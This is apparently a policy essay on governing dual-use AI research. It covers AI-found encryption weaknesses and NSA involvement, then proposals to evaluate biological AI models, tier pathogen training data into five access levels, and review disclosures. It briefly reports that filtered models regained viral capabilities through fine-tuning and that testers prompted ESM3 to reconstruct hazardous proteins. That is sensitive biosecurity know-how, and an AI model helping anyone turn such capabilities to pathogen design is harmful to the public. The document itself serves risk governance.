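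A case from 2026 falls somewhere between these examples. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered that some encryption used across the internet is weaker than people had thought, while testing models that their companies had not yet released. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that the companies had promptly reported them to the government. Newer encryption standards do not have these weaknesses, but moving to them takes time. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

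The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, wanted the research itself to slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, relies on two unnamed sources for its report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic since October. The joint statement describes restricted access, unpublished methods and new safeguards to stop the companies' models from helping anyone develop attacks, but it does not mention a pause.

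Publishing the warning but withholding the methods is close to what the government's biosecurity advisers first wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2011. It is a sensible compromise here as well, because the warning gives everyone a reason to upgrade, and until they do, the methods would mainly help attackers.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have openly attacked it for decades, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend on that.

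Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's view because it suggests that others with similar models could do the same. But VandeHei reports a different fear among intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work. A pause leaves less to steal, even if it doesn't stop a rival from making the discovery independently. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how far behind the rivals are and how well the companies protect their results, and outsiders know little about either.

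A standing review would probably not have stopped the tests, because companies have good reason to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and finding a weakness early gives defenders more time. The review would have helped by requiring a plan in advance, as DURC review does, for whom to tell, who could see the methods and what would justify a pause. Instead, the companies and the government seem to have settled much of this privately, after the discoveries.

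A standing body could also have been independent of the NSA. The agency has the expertise to judge these findings, but it also breaks codes and may benefit from a weakness that others do not know about. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency is considering a rule that would let it see significant findings first, along with security clearances for industry workers who do sensitive cryptography work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. A separate panel that included outside cryptographers could weigh the interests of ordinary encryption users against those of the intelligence agencies.

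Such a panel would need to work quickly and keep secrets. The 90 days that the 2026 biology policy allows for a recommendation would be a long time to wait after finding a serious weakness, and even a brief public report might help attackers find it. But secrecy also makes decisions hard to check. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. With no published criteria or record of decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether those models were dangerous or whether the government treated the companies alike.

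## Proposals to review only biological AI models and their training data

The DURC criteria cover almost every language model when applied to all of AI, so reviewers need a narrower scope. One group of proposals keeps the biology policies' focus on catastrophic biological harm. Under these proposals, reviewers would examine biological AI models, or the data used to train them, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than experiments.

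The idea is older than the 2024 policy. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), the think tank Institute for Progress asked the government to specify which computational tools should face limits on public access. The 2024 policy instead offered voluntary advice, which the 2026 policy omitted.

### From dangerous experiments to dangerous capabilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) starts from the experimental outcomes listed in the 2024 policy and describes what an AI model would have to do to help bring about each one. One listed outcome is a more transmissible pathogen, so an evaluator would ask whether a model can design or predict changes that increase transmissibility. The paper derives "capabilities of concern" in the same way from the policy's other categories, including virulence, host range, resistance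 to treatment and escape from immunity.

They advise against testing models on a list of named pathogens. Biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, so a dangerous trait need not come from a listed pathogen. A list can also make people stop looking for new threats. They grant that lists still work well for controlling access to the pathogens themselves.

Evaluators would begin with the capabilities that match Category 2 of the 2024 policy, which covered pathogens with pandemic potential. A toxin can kill many people, but it cannot spread from person to person. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety work pays more attention to common, smaller accidents, but they put pandemics first because nobody can test a model for every possible biological misuse.

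Most of the list was a forecast when they wrote it. Only one example, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, had full scientific validation. Models have improved since then. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes, all of which infect bacteria. They found no published case of anyone designing a new human pathogen with AI and showing in a laboratory that it worked.

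### Testing a model without making the virus

Pannu and colleagues want governments and model developers to establish standard tests for models to undergo before release. A model whose results crossed a threshold fixed in advance would face a known response, such as restricted access or a government assessment of its risks and benefits.

Such tests are hard to build. A language model can answer written questions about virology, but a protein model has to be tested on a computational task, such as predicting the effect of a mutation. Evaluators of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, adapted an existing performance benchmark for this purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that a model with little biological ability can do well on some sequence benchmarks by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length.

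A sound benchmark cannot prove that a design would work in a living cell. Someone would have to build and test it, and for a pathogen that could be an experiment the biology policies are meant to prevent. Under the 2026 policy, a federal agency could not fund the test if it counted as DGOF research. The government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on something harmless. It is hard to check how well a proxy predicts the dangerous skill, because that could also require building the pathogen.

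### Five levels of pathogen data

A second proposal would move the review earlier, to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The controls would apply to newly created data but not to existing public databases.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
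|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity, with hardware keys |
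| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also have to stay inside the environment. Existing environments were not designed for large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford.

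Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying cases, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, regardless of funding source. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could issue a first version for the research it funds.

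This design responds to several weaknesses of the DURC system, including its dependence on grants and on the judgment of local committees. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the DURC policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase. They expect the board to replace the phrase with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, committees could disagree about a dataset as they do about an experiment.

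Naming virus families would bring back a kind of list. Pannu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the data proposal, reject such lists for models. The two positions are compatible because evaluators can measure what a finished model does, but a committee has to classify a dataset before anyone has trained on it. A list at least gives the committee something definite to check.

### Why data, and not computing power or code

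President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ calculations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A computing threshold is easy to measure, but it would miss a small model trained on very dangerous data.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and code are now widely available, whereas new biological data still require money, expertise and a laboratory. They worry most about functional data, which link a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. These data are scarce. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies chapter, good datasets are hard to find outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Controlling the data might make it safer to release models openly,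 because people who downloaded a model's weights would lack the data to retrain it for harm.

The evidence comes from models whose developers left out viral data. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, removed about 10.6 million sequences from the training data of its open version. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 2.78 billion remaining natural proteins, so the removed sequences equal about 0.4% of that number. Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving out viral proteins "noticeably reduced" ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks, but they give no scores, so it is hard to judge how much protection the removal provided.

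Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the data proposal later trained the finished model further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

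These results show that viral sequences matter. But the higher levels are based on the assumption that functional data matter more. None of the three experiments tested this, because they all removed or added sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn the dangerous traits that way, the levels would need to be revised.

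### Restoring what a developer left out

The Evo 2 experiment is also the best evidence against relying on developers to filter their data. The team restored some of the missing ability with sequences from only 110 viruses, although Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest. They also report that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, without further training. They conclude that filtering is not enough by itself.

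Jassi Pannu, an author of both proposals, argues instead in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the data themselves need protection, because other people can add data left on the open web back to a released model. Protection works well for functional data that nobody has collected yet, but it does not help with viral sequences that are already public, which the proposal would leave where they are. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, reports that some experts think excluding pathogen data may not limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often use unrelated or widely accessible data.

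Filtering training data may work less well when a model can learn the same skill from other data. Hacking, for example, depends heavily on general programming skill, which a model can learn from ordinary code. A virus's behavior may be harder to work out from the rest of biology, because much of that behavior depends on facts that someone has to measure. Filtering could therefore work better in biology than in cybersecurity, though this advantage may shrink as biological models get better at generalizing.

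### Vaccine research and outbreaks

The data that could help someone design a dangerous virus also help people design vaccines and track outbreaks. Wheeler notes that the World Health Organization considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the virus's first genome on January 10, and within weeks laboratories worldwide were studying how it entered cells. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal allows officials to lift restrictions during an outbreak, but they would have had to act before anyone knew a pandemic was coming, perhaps through a committee that had not yet met.

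An automatic exception would be faster. Restrictions on a virus could lapse as soon as a health agency reported an outbreak in humans, and the board could restore them later. But functional data on a dangerous new virus would become public at once, and nobody could recall the data.

The objection is strongest at BDL-1. Bloomfield and colleagues say they want to restrict only a narrow subset of data, but this level covers new sequences from every virus that infects an animal or a plant. Disease surveillance routinely uses such sequences, and many are already public. Controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect far fewer people and protect data that are harder to replace. It would make sense to start with those two levels and add BDL-1 only if experiments showed that adding new sequences made models much more capable than public ones alone did.

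Some developers would prefer other safeguards. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told a federal agency that it expected no consensus on the most effective approach. One alternative is to control who can use a model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 framework from the biosecurity organization NTI|bio that bases access to each tool on its risk. Controlling access to models leaves the training data open to everyone, but it works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

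### Rules that stop at the border

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one country restricts a dataset and another publishes an equivalent, the restriction burdens the first country's scientists without preventing anyone from training a model on equivalent data.

The United States and China together account for most biological AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. An agreement between the two would therefore reach much of the field, though a laboratory in a third country could still publish the data. Publication rules also would not reveal what a government keeps for itself. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what models might learn from closed or state-controlled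 datasets.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no country benefits from the spread of these capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreement on data. However, that agreement was to share data, which is easier to verify than a promise to withhold it. National rules could still be useful in the meantime if most of the relevant data came from the countries that adopted them.

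### A disclosure procedure that an institution could use now

An institution can review its own findings before any law requires it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a review procedure for the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organization RAND. The procedure covers hazardous information in general, including information from work on AI in biology, and has no list of biological agents.

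1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form of 10 questions about what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it and what good it might do. This usually takes less than half an hour, and a project with no apparent hazard can skip most of the questions.
2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team answers 16 more detailed questions. This takes about an hour.
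3. The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid turns the two scores into a risk group.
4. The organization's leaders decide what to do, and may call in an independent review entity to advise them.
5. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, in case the project produced something unexpected.

Projects in the lowest risk group need no action. In the second group, the team publishes its results without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets. In the third, the team shares results only with selected people who need them, and in the most serious cases it does not do the research. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the second group.

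The repeated assessment suits AI projects, and even a university with one biosafety officer could manage the forms. But the scores need care because, as Atanda and colleagues warn, the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For an outbreak that would kill a million people, those are 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. The procedure also depends on researchers recognizing a hazard, and the organization makes every decision internally, even though it may want to publish the work. Laboratories would have to adapt the procedure because it covers information, not materials or equipment.

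### What governments and laboratories have adopted

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted the capabilities of concern as a formal standard, or the data levels in any form. In September Chan and colleagues still described the levels as a proposal and listed the lack of standard capability thresholds among the gaps in oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, but Pannu and colleagues note that it exempts models used only for scientific research.

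Developers have adopted some of the ideas voluntarily. The teams behind ESM3 and Evo 2 left out viral data before anyone had proposed the five data levels, and had to decide for themselves what to exclude. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a commitment to evaluate biological AI systems before release, though it does not define which capabilities to test for. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the data-level framework, but *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes what they endorsed as an appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI, so they may not all support the levels.

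RAND's procedure has come closest to regular use. The team tried it in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on existing RAND projects, but no other institution seems to have announced adopting it.
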